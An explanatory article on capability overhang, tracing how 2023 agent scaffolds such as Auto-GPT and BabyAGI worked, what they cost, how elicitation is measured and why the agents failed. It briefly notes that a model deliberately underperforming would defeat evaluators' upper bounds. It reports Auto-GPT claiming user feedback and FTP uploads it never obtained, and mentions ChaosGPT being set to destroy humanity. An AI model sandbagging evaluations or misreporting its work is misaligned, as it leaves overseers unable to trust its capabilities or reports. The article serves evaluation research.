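# What the 2023 wave of hobbyist AI agents revealed about capability overhang

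## How an agent loop works, and what capability overhang means

In the spring of 2023, weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, independent programmers published short programs that let the model pursue a goal through many steps without a person typing each instruction. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were the best known. The programmers didn't retrain GPT-4, which OpenAI kept on its own servers, but changed only the software around it. Their programs became a test case for capability overhang, which is ability that a trained model already has but that current ways of using it don't bring out.

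Capability overhang matters because AI companies and outside evaluators test models before release, and companies base their release decisions partly on the results. If users can get far more out of the same model a month later with a short program, the tests understated what the model could do.

### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It can write a command to delete a file, but it can't run the command itself. That requires a scaffold, also called a harness, which is an ordinary program that prompts the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds back the results. The model and scaffold together make an agent. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold must also include the record of earlier steps in each prompt. That record must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

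Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out a simple and influential version of the loop; the name joins "reason" and "act". Suppose the question is which of two magazines is older, and the agent may consult Wikipedia. One cycle goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, which holds the question and a few worked examples of how to proceed. Yao and colleagues wrote six by hand for questions of this kind.
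2. The model writes a thought: it needs the founding date of each magazine and will look up the first.
3. The model writes an action in a fixed format, here *search* with the magazine's name. The other two actions are *lookup*, which finds the next sentence containing a given string, and *finish*, which submits an answer.
4. The scaffold recognises the command and runs it. A search returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page, or five similar names if no such page exists.
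5. The scaffold adds that result, the "observation", to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model.

The next cycle looks up the second magazine, and the one after that compares the dates and finishes.

At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the list of everything it has observed and done, and it picks its next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. An agent that only acts chooses from a set $A$ of operations on the outside world, such as a search. ReAct enlarges the set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is all of language. A thought is an action from $L$. It changes nothing outside and returns no observation. It only lengthens the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, so that later steps can build on it. The model doesn't change during a task, so the agent learns only through text added to its context, where bad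 thoughts remain along with good ones.

How much this helps depends heavily on the task. Yao and colleagues tried it with PaLM, a large Google model, on ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands. The agent completed 71% of the games with the best of six prompts, but at most 45% when the thoughts were removed from the examples in the prompts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia passages, PaLM answered 27.4% correctly using the loop, slightly fewer than the 29.4% it answered correctly by reasoning in writing without tools. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of a sample of the loop's wrong answers to faulty reasoning, a category that includes agents stuck repeating their own earlier thoughts and actions.

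Researchers disagree about why the loop did so well on the household game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not on the alternation of thought and action or the specific content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms could disrupt performance. This matters for claims about hidden ability because an example that nearly solves the task gives the model part of the solution.

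### Two kinds of overhang

Before large language models existed, forecasters used "overhang" to refer to computing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. The first such system would then quickly become many. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in *Superintelligence* when discussing how abruptly AI might go from human level to far beyond it. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a close variant, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The meaning has since drifted enough that one forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, proposes separate terms for overhangs before and after human-level AI.

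In all of these cases, the idle resource is chips, and the missing piece is software that nobody has written yet. In a capability overhang, the software exists as a trained model, and the missing piece is a good way to use it. That piece can be very cheap. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed "post-training enhancements", including AutoGPT, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Techniques that needed further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. The prompting methods and agents needed no further training, though running one of the agents cost about 80 times as much as a plain query.

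The word "overhang" was in use for trained models by late 2022. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, used it in a newsletter two days before ChatGPT came out. *Import AI 310* (Clark, 2022) responded to a list of 137 abilities that language models seem to acquire abruptly as they grow. People knew about those abilities only because somebody had built a test for each one. Presumably there were others that nobody had thought to test for, and Clark called this a "capabilities overhang". Whether he coined the phrase is unclear. The following March, in *Import AI 321*, Clark (2023) applied it to the newly released GPT-4, writing that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do, and that its smarter uses would emerge over months and years through "a process of collective discovery". Auto-GPT followed within days.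 Both passages are conjecture, and neither includes an estimate of how much unused ability there was.

The phrase "already present" is the unclear part of the definition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). That works well enough for a model answering questions, but with a scaffold it is less clear what "it" refers to. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, points out that an evaluator can define the system as the bare model, in which case a scaffold only changes the input the model receives, or as everything deployed, in which case a new scaffold makes a new system.

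Capability overhang refers to abilities of the bare model, so those abilities need to be separated from what the scaffold contributes. If an agent answers a question by finding the answer on a web page, the model could already search and read, but the fact came from the page. The ALFWorld result makes this separation easier because both versions of the agent could type the same commands. The extra 26 points came from text alone, some of it written by the model and some, if the later critique is right, taken from the examples.

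### Elicitation and fair comparison

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra computation or further training. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), prompt optimisation, several agents working together, and any tools that "will maximize its performance". METR (2024), which had tested GPT-4 before its release when METR was still called ARC Evals, set a more limited aim in its guidelines. It wanted a score that reflects abilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Under this standard, evaluators don't have to anticipate every future invention, but they do have to judge which ones are plausible.

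The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation reports and the best score someone else gets from the same model on the same tasks. People also use the phrase for the difference between the reported score and the model's true maximum. Nobody can observe that maximum, so the measurable gap is at best a minimum estimate of the true one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures a different "publication elicitation gap", which is largely a lag between the models that academic papers test and the best models available at the time. The paper also argues that any claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes an account of how the testers elicited the result. Most papers omit that account. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models in the paper's audit, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

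Before two scores can show an elicitation gap, five things have to match: the model version, the tasks, the grading, the number of attempts and the token budget. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.) The scaffold, prompts and tools may differ, since they are what the comparison is about. Matching the rest is harder than it sounds, as Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, explains in a newsletter on the subject:

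- OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, because of trouble with its infrastructure. The 23 missing problems leave 4.6 percentage points of uncertainty about the full score.
- Some benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can move the result noticeably.
- Several companies may serve the same openly available model, and some of them cut its answers short. In one case the setting for reasoning effort did not correctly reach the company serving the model from the intermediary that relayed the requests, so the low, medium and high settings all performed alike.

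A higher test score can also be due to noise. Epoch AI ran one model on a 198-question science test with various prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on so few questions. An outsider who beats a published score by four points on a test of that size may therefore not have found a real improvement.

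Attempts and tokens are awkward items on the list, because extra computation is itself a form of elicitation. An outsider who uses ten times as much computation as the evaluator and scores higher has shown that the model can do more than the evaluator measured, which matters to anyone worried about misuse, but hasn't shown that the evaluator missed a technique. Unless both sides use the same amount of computation, or at least state how much they used, readers can't tell whether the gap in scores comes from better methods, more computation, or both.

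The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. Benchmarks often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$ this comes to about 65%, so an agent that looks nearly useless on a single try will usually solve the task if it gets ten. The formula applies to each task separately, and using an average success rate for $p$ can overstate the result. If the agent solves half the tasks 20% of the time and the other half never, its average single-try score is still 10%, but its pass@10 is only about 45%.

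Real evaluations show the same effect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity case in which GPT-4 Turbo, with a particular scaffold, exploited 71% of one class of software flaw on a single attempt and 100% with several. The higher figure is the relevant one if the user can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer system usually can, but ten answers with one correct among them are of little use to someone seeking a medical diagnosis, who usually can't tell which one is right.

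### Why a failure proves less than a success

Completing a task shows that an agent can do it, but a failure shows only that this attempt, with this prompt and scaffold, did not bring the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be.

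A success is evidence of capability only if the grading is sound. Epoch AI warns that agents with web access sometimes find a benchmark's answers online. A pass earned that way shows only that the agent can search. Failures are also evidence. If an agent fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 3%, because an agent with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 only about one time in twenty. That limit applies to the agent exactly as the evaluator built it. More attempts would tighten the limit, but they wouldn't show what the same model could do with a different scaffold.

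Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* takes the opposite approach, defining a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Redwood's bound rests on assumptions about how good the elicitation is, which the post calls "a messy empirical question", and Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of a current model if they were better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities. Evaluators could have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. They can therefore set an upper bound if they can credibly say that they tried harder than anyone will after release. Even then, the bound would fail if the model deliberately underperformed. Mahran proves that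 under fairly general conditions no test of behaviour alone can expose an exact imitation of a weaker model. The record since 2023 can help to show whether evaluators have tried that hard.

One question is whether the 2023 agents revealed hidden ability in GPT-4. They did so only if the loop let the model finish tasks that it could not finish in a chat window, and if the work came from the model rather than from the person who wrote the prompt. The agents' popularity is not evidence either way.

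It is also unclear whether outsiders regularly get more out of models than pre-deployment evaluations did. A few spectacular cases can't settle this, because people publish large gaps and rarely report small ones. The size of the gap may also have changed over time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the "elicitation overhang" has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because companies now use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to draw out much of the ability that was easy to reach. On that view, unused ability is most likely to remain in messy real-world work whose results are hard to check.

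## How Auto-GPT and BabyAGI worked and why they spread

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it in a chat window, up to a usage cap, but programmers who wanted to call it from their own software had to join a waiting list. OpenAI offered faster access to developers who contributed tests of the model, according to TechBriefly's *What is GPT-4 and how to use it* (2023).

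People started trying to run businesses from the chat window almost at once. The Decoder's *HustleGPT* describes the fad, which began when Jackson Fall told GPT-4 that it had $100 to turn into as much money as possible, legally, and that he would do everything it said and keep it informed of the cash total. GPT-4 proposed a website about eco-friendly products, wrote a prompt for an image generator to draw the logo, and allocated $40 to Facebook and Instagram advertising. Fall did a scaffold's job by hand, carrying out each action and typing the result back in. The public could therefore see that GPT-4 was able to propose a plausible next step before hobbyists automated the loop, primarily by replacing the person doing the typing.

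Toran Bruce Richards, one of those hobbyists, wrote Auto-GPT and runs a small Edinburgh company called Significant Gravitas. Packt's *Overview of Auto-GPT* dates the first release to 16 March, under the name Entrepreneur-GPT. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, gives 30 March, the day Richards posted a demonstration video on Twitter. Both dates may be right, since Packt says hardly anyone noticed the project before the end of the month.

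Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had seen people treat ChatGPT as a startup co-founder and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. Nakajima built a prototype and described it on Twitter on 28 March. A friend nicknamed it "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. Nakajima told Kahn that it became clear only then that the program would work better as a general task agent than as a startup founder. A cut-down version went onto the code-sharing site GitHub around 2 April.

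ARC Evals had already put GPT-4 in a loop in its tests before the model's release, but anyone could download Auto-GPT and BabyAGI.

### Inside Auto-GPT

The user gave Auto-GPT a purpose and some goals. An early version came with three goals already filled in: increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage multiple businesses. The scaffold put the goals in a long prompt with rules, a numbered list of commands and a required reply format. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a user's log from 18 April, preserves part of the prompt, including instructions to reflect on past decisions and to use as few steps as possible because every command has a cost.

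The reply had to be in JSON, a text format that a program can split into labelled parts. If the goal was to find out which libraries in Leeds open on Sundays, the model's first reply might have looked like this:

```
{
    "thoughts": {
        "text": "I should find a list of the city's libraries.",
        "reasoning": "I need their names before I can check hours.",
        "plan": "- find a list\n- open each page\n- save the hours",
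        "criticism": "The list may be out of date.",
        "speak": "I am looking for a list of libraries."
    },
    "command": {
        "name": "google",
        "args": {"input": "public libraries in Leeds"}
    }
}
```

The scaffold acted only on the command. The thoughts had the same role as in the ReAct loop, though Richards's format also required self-criticism at every step and a short summary that a speech service could read aloud.

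One early version of the prompt offered commands to search Google, read a web page to answer a question, read and write files, run a Python program, and shut down once the task was complete. Other commands started more copies of a language model, gave them subtasks and exchanged messages with them. The list alone is weak evidence of what the program could do, because in another early version the commands were placeholders. A search there returned only the words "Executing Google Search with term" and the query, and the model had to continue with that line as its result.

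Memory was the harder problem. GPT-4's context window held 8,192 tokens, as OpenAI's *GPT-4* records, which is about 6,000 words, and a long run soon outgrew it. Auto-GPT at first kept a plain list of notes, which the model could add to or delete from and which went into every prompt whole. In early April a code change called *Pinecone Vectorized Memory* replaced the list with a vector database, which finds stored text by its meaning. An OpenAI model converts each passage into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The database then compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

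$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The scaffold used this in four steps:

1. After each command, it joined the model's reply, the result and any comment from the user into one passage and stored it.
2. Before the next call, it computed an embedding of the last five messages and fetched the ten most similar passages.
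3. It discarded the least similar of these until the instructions and memories together took up no more than 2,500 tokens.
4. It filled the remaining space with recent messages, newest first, leaving 1,000 tokens for the reply.

The search looked for passages similar to the last five messages, so it was likely to often return records of those same messages, which the prompt already included. The database was also much bigger than the job required. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an enthusiastic newsletter article from that April, asks in its closing notes why everyone was using Pinecone, a commercial database, to store about ten things. Later versions of *Auto-GPT* stored what the developers called long-term memory in a local file by default and, with most storage options, erased it at the start of each run.

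In outline, the whole program was this:

```
goals   = what the user typed
memory  = empty
history = empty

repeat:
    recalled = passages in memory most similar to recent history
    prompt   = rules + goals + commands + reply format
               + recalled + as much recent history as fits
               + "Determine which next command to use"
    reply    = model(prompt)
    if not in continuous mode:
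        wait for the user to approve, comment or quit
    result   = run(command in reply)
    add reply, result and comment to memory and history
```

By default, *Auto-GPT* needed a person's approval before it executed each reply. According to the project's introductory page as of 9 April, users had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after every action. A later version let them approve a chosen number of steps at once. Continuous mode removed the approval step, but the developers advised against using it, warning that the program might run forever or do things the user would never have authorised.

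The approvals make it hard to judge how autonomous the agents were. A user who reads every proposed command, rejects the bad ones and types in advice is supplying judgement, and a video of a successful run doesn't show how much.

GPT-4 also may not have been choosing the commands. Richards called the project "An Autonomous GPT-4 Experiment", and its first code did call GPT-4. But a programmer noted in the April code that the main loop "hardcodes the model to use GPT3.5", OpenAI's older and much cheaper model. A slightly later copy, *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py*, still calls the model labeled "fast" in the settings rather than the "smart" one. Users with access to GPT-4 could assign it to the fast slot. Those still on OpenAI's waiting list could run the program in a mode that used GPT-3.5 for everything. Much of what people saw Auto-GPT do that spring may therefore be no evidence either way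 about hidden ability in GPT-4.

### Inside BabyAGI

Nakajima's BabyAGI had 105 lines of working code, while Auto-GPT had grown to about 7,300 by mid-April. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks and used three prompts, each giving the model a different role.

The first prompt had the model carry out a task. In Outlines' *babyagi.py*, a simplified translation, it begins "You are an AI who performs one task based on the following objective", and then gives the objective and the task. The second prompt gave the model the objective, the latest result and the current task list, and had it create new tasks that followed from them. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a toolkit for chaining prompts together, reproduces the opening of this second prompt. The third prompt had the model put the list in a better order and number it so that the scaffold could read it back in.

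```
objective = what the user typed
tasks     = [first task]

repeat:
    task    = take the first item from tasks
    context = stored results most relevant to the objective
    result  = model("perform this task", objective, context, task)
    store task and result
    new     = model("create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    add new to tasks
    tasks   = model("reorder this list", objective, tasks)
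```

The original BabyAGI had no rule for deciding that the objective had been met. Each pass removed one task from the list and added any new ones the model suggested. If the model suggested three every time, a list that started with one task would have 101 after 50 passes. LangChain's version stopped when the list was empty or after a set number of passes.

The original also took no actions, because the result of every task in the loop above is just more text from the model. Kahn reports that it "didn't actually execute its responses". Given Nakajima's objective of starting and growing a mobile AI startup, the program might create a task to survey competing apps. The model would then write the survey from its training data alone, and the scaffold would store it as finished work for later tasks to build on. LangChain's *BabyAGI* shows a run that produces a sensible list of tasks but no concrete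 results, then fixes the problem by adding tools. Within about two weeks, other developers, including LangChain's, had versions that could act on the internet.

The original BabyAGI is the cleaner design for studying capability overhang. It gave the model no new information, so any improvement over a chat window would have to come from how it divided up the work. But Nakajima released it without measurements, and people judged it by how its task lists looked.

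### What a run cost

OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023), as archived three days after the launch, lists GPT-4 at $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* (2023) gives the same prices. A run of $n$ steps, each with $x$ tokens in and $y$ tokens out, therefore cost

$$C = n \left( 0.03 \cdot \frac{x}{1000} + 0.06 \cdot \frac{y}{1000} \right) \text{ dollars.}$$

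A step with 6,400 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens nearly filled the context window. It cost $0.192 for input and $0.096 for output, or $0.288 in total, so 50 such steps cost $14.40.

Two thirds of that money pays for input. The model has already processed most of this input, because the scaffold resends the rules, the goals and the recent history at every step. The early steps of a run cost slightly less because there is little history to send. If the first prompt is 1,000 tokens long and every step adds its 1,600 tokens of output, the prompt reaches its limit on the fifth step, and the shorter prompts before then save only 36 cents.

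A larger context window would have eased the memory problem but cost more. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for a version of GPT-4 that accepted about 32,000 tokens, so a 30,000-token prompt cost $1.80, not including the model's output.

Richards's own spending was on a similar scale. According to the donation request on the project's page, a full day of development could easily cost $20, enough for 69 of the steps above. Runs with GPT-3.5 in the main loop were far cheaper. BabyAGI's prompts were shorter than Auto-GPT's, but it made three calls for every task.

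These sums are small for a company but large for a hobbyist, particularly when the program cannot reliably detect when it is stuck. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk of these agents was accidentally running up a large bill. The prices also discouraged people from measuring how often the agents succeeded. Repeating a 50-step task 20 times, enough for a rough success rate, would have cost $288, and people posting videos on Twitter had little reason to spend it.

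### Why the projects spread

Packt traces the surge of interest to 2 April, when Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher then at OpenAI, shared one of Richards's posts and called Auto-GPT the next frontier of prompt engineering. Latent Space wrote later that month that Auto-GPT had been the top trending project on GitHub and a top topic on Twitter over the previous two weeks, far ahead of every other open-source AI project. A GitHub star is only a bookmark, which a user adds with a single click. The index Ecosyste.ms counted 161,310 stars for Auto-GPT on 25 April 2024, along with 42,098 forks, which are copies that other users make to modify the code. A later Ecosyste.ms count gives 178,271 stars. BabyAGI had 22,148 stars in an undated count by SourcePulse's *babyagi*.

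The technique wasn't new. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023), last updated on 19 April, has 13 entries, including ReAct and several other academic systems that predate GPT-4. It quotes Harrison Chase, creator of the LangChain toolkit, describing the toolkit's agents as "NOT a new idea, just a reframing." Latent Space mentions a 2021 demonstration in which GPT-3, two model generations before GPT-4, used a web browser to buy AirPods. OpenAI had also just announced plugins that let ChatGPT call outside services, though only for people who got through another waiting list.

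Richards and Nakajima mostly added packaging. Earlier agents answered benchmark questions or did one kind of task, whereas Auto-GPT and BabyAGI took any goal a user could type and kept going. Both were free apart from OpenAI's charges. Installing Auto-GPT took a few typed commands and an OpenAI account, and a programmer could read all of BabyAGI in a few minutes. Kahn attributes BabyAGI's popularity to that simplicity and to its whimsical name. He also points out that Adept and Inflection, two startups building commercial AI assistants, had raised $415 million and $225 million, and that free programs a few weeks old now looked like a threat to them.

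Variants followed within days. Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT* describes Robo-GPT, which appeared on 4 April as a simpler rewrite with fewer features. AgentGPT ran a similar loop in a web browser, so people who had never installed a Python program could try it. An anonymous user gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT, which drew mainstream press attention to the project. People also posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, researching products, preparing for podcasts, and writing and debugging software.

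Most of this evidence has a selection problem, because someone whose agent spent $10 repeating steps without progress had less reason to post a video. The academic agents on the list at least had scores. Reflexion, for example, reported success in 97% of ALFWorld's household tasks. Auto-GPT's developers made no comparable claim. They wrote on the project's page that it might not perform well in complex business settings, and asked users to share their results if it did.

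### What people made of them in April 2023

Karpathy also had a reservation, which circulated less widely than his enthusiasm. Latent Space quotes his remark that GPT models, unlike people, are "completely unaware of their own strengths and limitations", such as a finite context window and very limited mental arithmetic. An unlucky output can also make them go badly wrong. On this view, a scaffold is meant to compensate for the model's lack of self-knowledge, and a better scaffold could plausibly bring out much more capability.

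Latent Space made the enthusiasts' fullest case in an article that called agents the next "killer app" after ChatGPT. It argued that software is valuable because it saves human time, and that a chatbot saves only some of that time because a person has to write every prompt. Auto-GPT needed a person only to approve steps, and its continuous mode removed even that. Models could already reason in writing, look things up, operate a browser and call other software. The missing ability was planning, which the article took to include setting priorities and learning from mistakes.

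That last point is evidence against a large overhang. Latent Space noted that Microsoft researchers who studied GPT-4 had named planning as a notable weakness, and it concluded that reliable agents would probably need better models. It compared the agents of 2023 to the self-driving cars of about 2015 and expected people to hand over control during the following decade. If GPT-4 was weak at planning, running it in a loop could expose that weakness but couldn't fix it.

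Others worried more about risk. Etzioni thought language models were quite limited by themselves but that agents built on them were "potentially much more powerful". He could easily imagine cases where such agents would be hard to control. Kahn noted that a program able to write and run code could carry out cyberattacks or fraud, and that a careless instruction might lead an agent to buy things its user never wanted.

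That April, some writers on LessWrong and other forums about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) argued that scaffolds had changed the risks. A chatbot stops after answering, but a scaffold gives the same model a standing goal, a memory and tools. Anyone can therefore make the model pursue an aim over many steps, without further training or the developer's agreement. A company that has judged its model safe as a chatbot has then examined only one of the ways people will use it. Some of these writers also saw a reason for optimism, because these agents keep their goals and plans in plain English, where people can inspect them. That helps only if the written thoughts guide the actions, and there is reason to doubt that they do, because later experiments on ReAct prompting found that the specific content of the thoughts made little difference to performance.

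The argument about standing goals concerns what a scaffold adds to any model that is good enough, so it doesn't depend on how well the 2023 agents worked. The scaffold doesn't remove the model's training, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, noted with approval that BabyAGI had refused to turn the world into paperclips when a user set it that objective. ChaosGPT's operator met no such refusal at the start. Two anecdotes are too few to show how often a model still refuses when it runs in a loop.

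The investor Nathan Benaich, whom Kahn also interviewed, saw an exciting opportunity in agents. But he thought it was still unclear which jobs they suited and how robust they would be when many people gave them tasks that hadn't been prepared for a demonstration.

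## What the 2023 agents failed at

Reviewers soon gave the agents tasks that nobody had prepared for a demonstration. A writer for Tom's Hardware, a computing website, tried Auto-GPT and BabyAGI over a couple of weeks and couldn't find one practical job that either did well. In the most successful session, Auto-GPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to build a three-page website for an invented design company. It produced the three files, but the design was poor and the agent had made up its description of the company.

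One review describes several runs in enough detail to suggest whether the model or the scaffold was at fault, but a single review isn't enough to establish how often the agents failed. Researchers published more runs later that year.

### What went wrong, and why

BabyAGI often redid finished work. The reviewer asked it for five how-to articles about Windows 11. It listed some topics and wrote the first article, then replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. The scaffold made this likely, because its prompt for creating new tasks included no list of finished ones.

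Models also repeated steps when the record of those steps was in the prompt. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, ran Auto-GPT on the household games of ALFWorld. In one game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. Running on GPT-3.5, it looked at shelf 2, saw a credit card and a pen, and moved on to shelf 3. The researchers then reran the game, adding to the prompt a command suggested by a smaller model that was stuck on shelf 2. This time GPT-3.5 went back to shelf 2 and wrote in Auto-GPT's self-criticism field that it should have been more thorough the first time. The weakness here was in the model, since GPT-4 ignored most bad suggestions. Across all the games, the suggestions cut GPT-3.5's success rate from 7.5% to 3.0%, while GPT-4's rose from 48.5% to 51.5%.

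A scaffold can interrupt such loops. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit for building agents and an ALFWorld agent made with it, which also got stuck. Wu and colleagues changed the scaffold to give the model a few basic facts, such as that it must take an object before examining it, whenever it chose the same action three times in a row. The average success rate rose from 54% to 69%. But Wu and colleagues chose those facts after studying failed runs, so part of the gain came from people.

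Auto-GPT's scaffold put the goals into every prompt and dropped only older history, so a full context window was more likely to make the agent forget what it had done than what its goals were. The reviewer's clearest case of a lost instruction may have a different cause. The reviewer told Auto-GPT that the design company did not collect or sell user data, yet the privacy policy it wrote listed names, addresses and browsing behaviour among the things the company might collect. The agent had planned to delegate the pages to a second copy of the model, which would have received only the instructions that the first copy wrote for it. Those instructions may have omitted the detail, or the model may have fallen back on the usual wording of privacy policies.

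Auto-GPT sometimes reported results it had invented. While writing a Windows tutorial, it proposed testing the text on a sample group of users. The reviewer, curious how it would find any, approved the step. About ten seconds later the agent reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", though the text had barely changed. During a website job, it wrote about uploading the files to a server, though it had no login details and, as far as the reviewer knew, no command for uploading. Its next thoughts referred to "our successes with FTP(S) transfer". The model produced these false statements, and the scaffold made them worse by copying the model's thoughts into later prompts as part of the history, without checking them against the commands it had actually run.

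The agents also handled websites badly. Yang and colleagues tested them on WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products copied from Amazon, where the agent searches, clicks and buys with text commands. One instruction asked for a folding faux-leather storage ottoman, 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres, for under $160. GPT-4 clicked on an item that another model had suggested, and wrote that it matched the size, material and price. But that item's title gave its size as 40 by 40, and another faux-leather ottoman on the same page was listed at 60 by 40 by 40 for $100. The first item may have come in other sizes, but GPT-4 hadn't opened it yet and had no basis for saying that the size matched. That was the model's reading error, but the scaffold contributed to a different problem. With a limit of 20 steps per task, Auto-GPT with GPT-4 bought something in only 68% of them.

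The agents also didn't ask for information they lacked. The reviewer had told Auto-GPT almost nothing about the design company. A human contractor would have asked for details, but Auto-GPT wrote about a "team of experienced developers" instead. Its early command list had no command for asking the user a question. The user could supply the missing details when approving a step, but had to notice the problem first. The model was probably part of the problem too, since the reviewer had never seen a chatbot ask a follow-up question either. Benchmark designers later started testing for this. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* includes a category for unclear or incomplete instructions.

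Finally, BabyAGI didn't stop on its own. After covering the five Windows topics it had been asked for, it kept finding new ones until the reviewer pressed Ctrl+C. This was purely a scaffold fault, as the program had no stopping rule, and a limit on the number of steps would have fixed it. Auto-GPT had a shutdown command, but the model had to decide when to use it, so the reviewer added stopping to the list of goals to be safe. A model that makes this decision may also stop before the task is done. With Claude, a model from Anthropic, Auto-GPT completed 79% of the ALFWorld games by Yang and colleagues' count, but it had done the task correctly in only 8%.

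### How errors compound

The reviewer pointed out that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make plenty of mistakes in a chat window too, but that an agent keeps going down the wrong path. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of success is then

$$P = p^n.$$

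At 95% reliability per step, an agent completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time. Over 50 steps, the figures are 8% and 61%. An agent with 95% reliability per step is more likely to fail than succeed once a task reaches 14 steps, and one with 99% reliability once it reaches 69. So a model can seem dependable in a chat window, where a person checks each answer, and still fail most long tasks.

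The formula also implies that a modest improvement in the model can turn a useless agent into a useful one, which complicates claims about capability overhang. If a 2023 scaffold that failed with its original model works with a later one, the reason may be that the later model is a few percentage points more reliable at each step.

Real agents break both assumptions, most obviously when they notice a mistake and repair it. If an agent catches and fixes a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do any harm, the chance of success becomes

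$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p = 0.95$ and repairs an error with probability $r = 0.8$, its effective success rate per step is $p + (1 - p)r = 0.99$. This is the same rate as that of an agent that makes a fifth as many errors and repairs none. A scaffold can raise $r$ without changing the model, for example by running a program's tests and returning the error messages to the model.

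Later agents depended heavily on fixing their own errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search 1,634 records of agent runs for errors and corrections. On two benchmarks, one for writing scientific code and one for reproducing published research, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent eventually succeeded. Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to complete the task. This is only a correlation, and easier tasks may also have errors that are easier to fix.

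GPT-4 could sometimes do this in 2023. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) gave it OpenAI's web-browsing tool and asked it the colour of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*. It searched for the object's colour, read a page, then searched for the colour of the parachute and correctly answered orange and white.

Wu and colleagues found that Auto-GPT could repeat an error without repairing it. They gave it two hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and ran each one three times with GPT-4. It failed all six times for the same reason. The model wrote Python code that computed a result but did not print it, so the scaffold had no output to return to the model. The model never added the missing line, a fix that would take a programmer minutes. On a third problem, where a person supplied hints along the way, Auto-GPT failed three more times,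 twice because of trouble running code. Extra attempts would eventually have succeeded if the errors were independent, but retrying cannot get around a fault that recurs every time.

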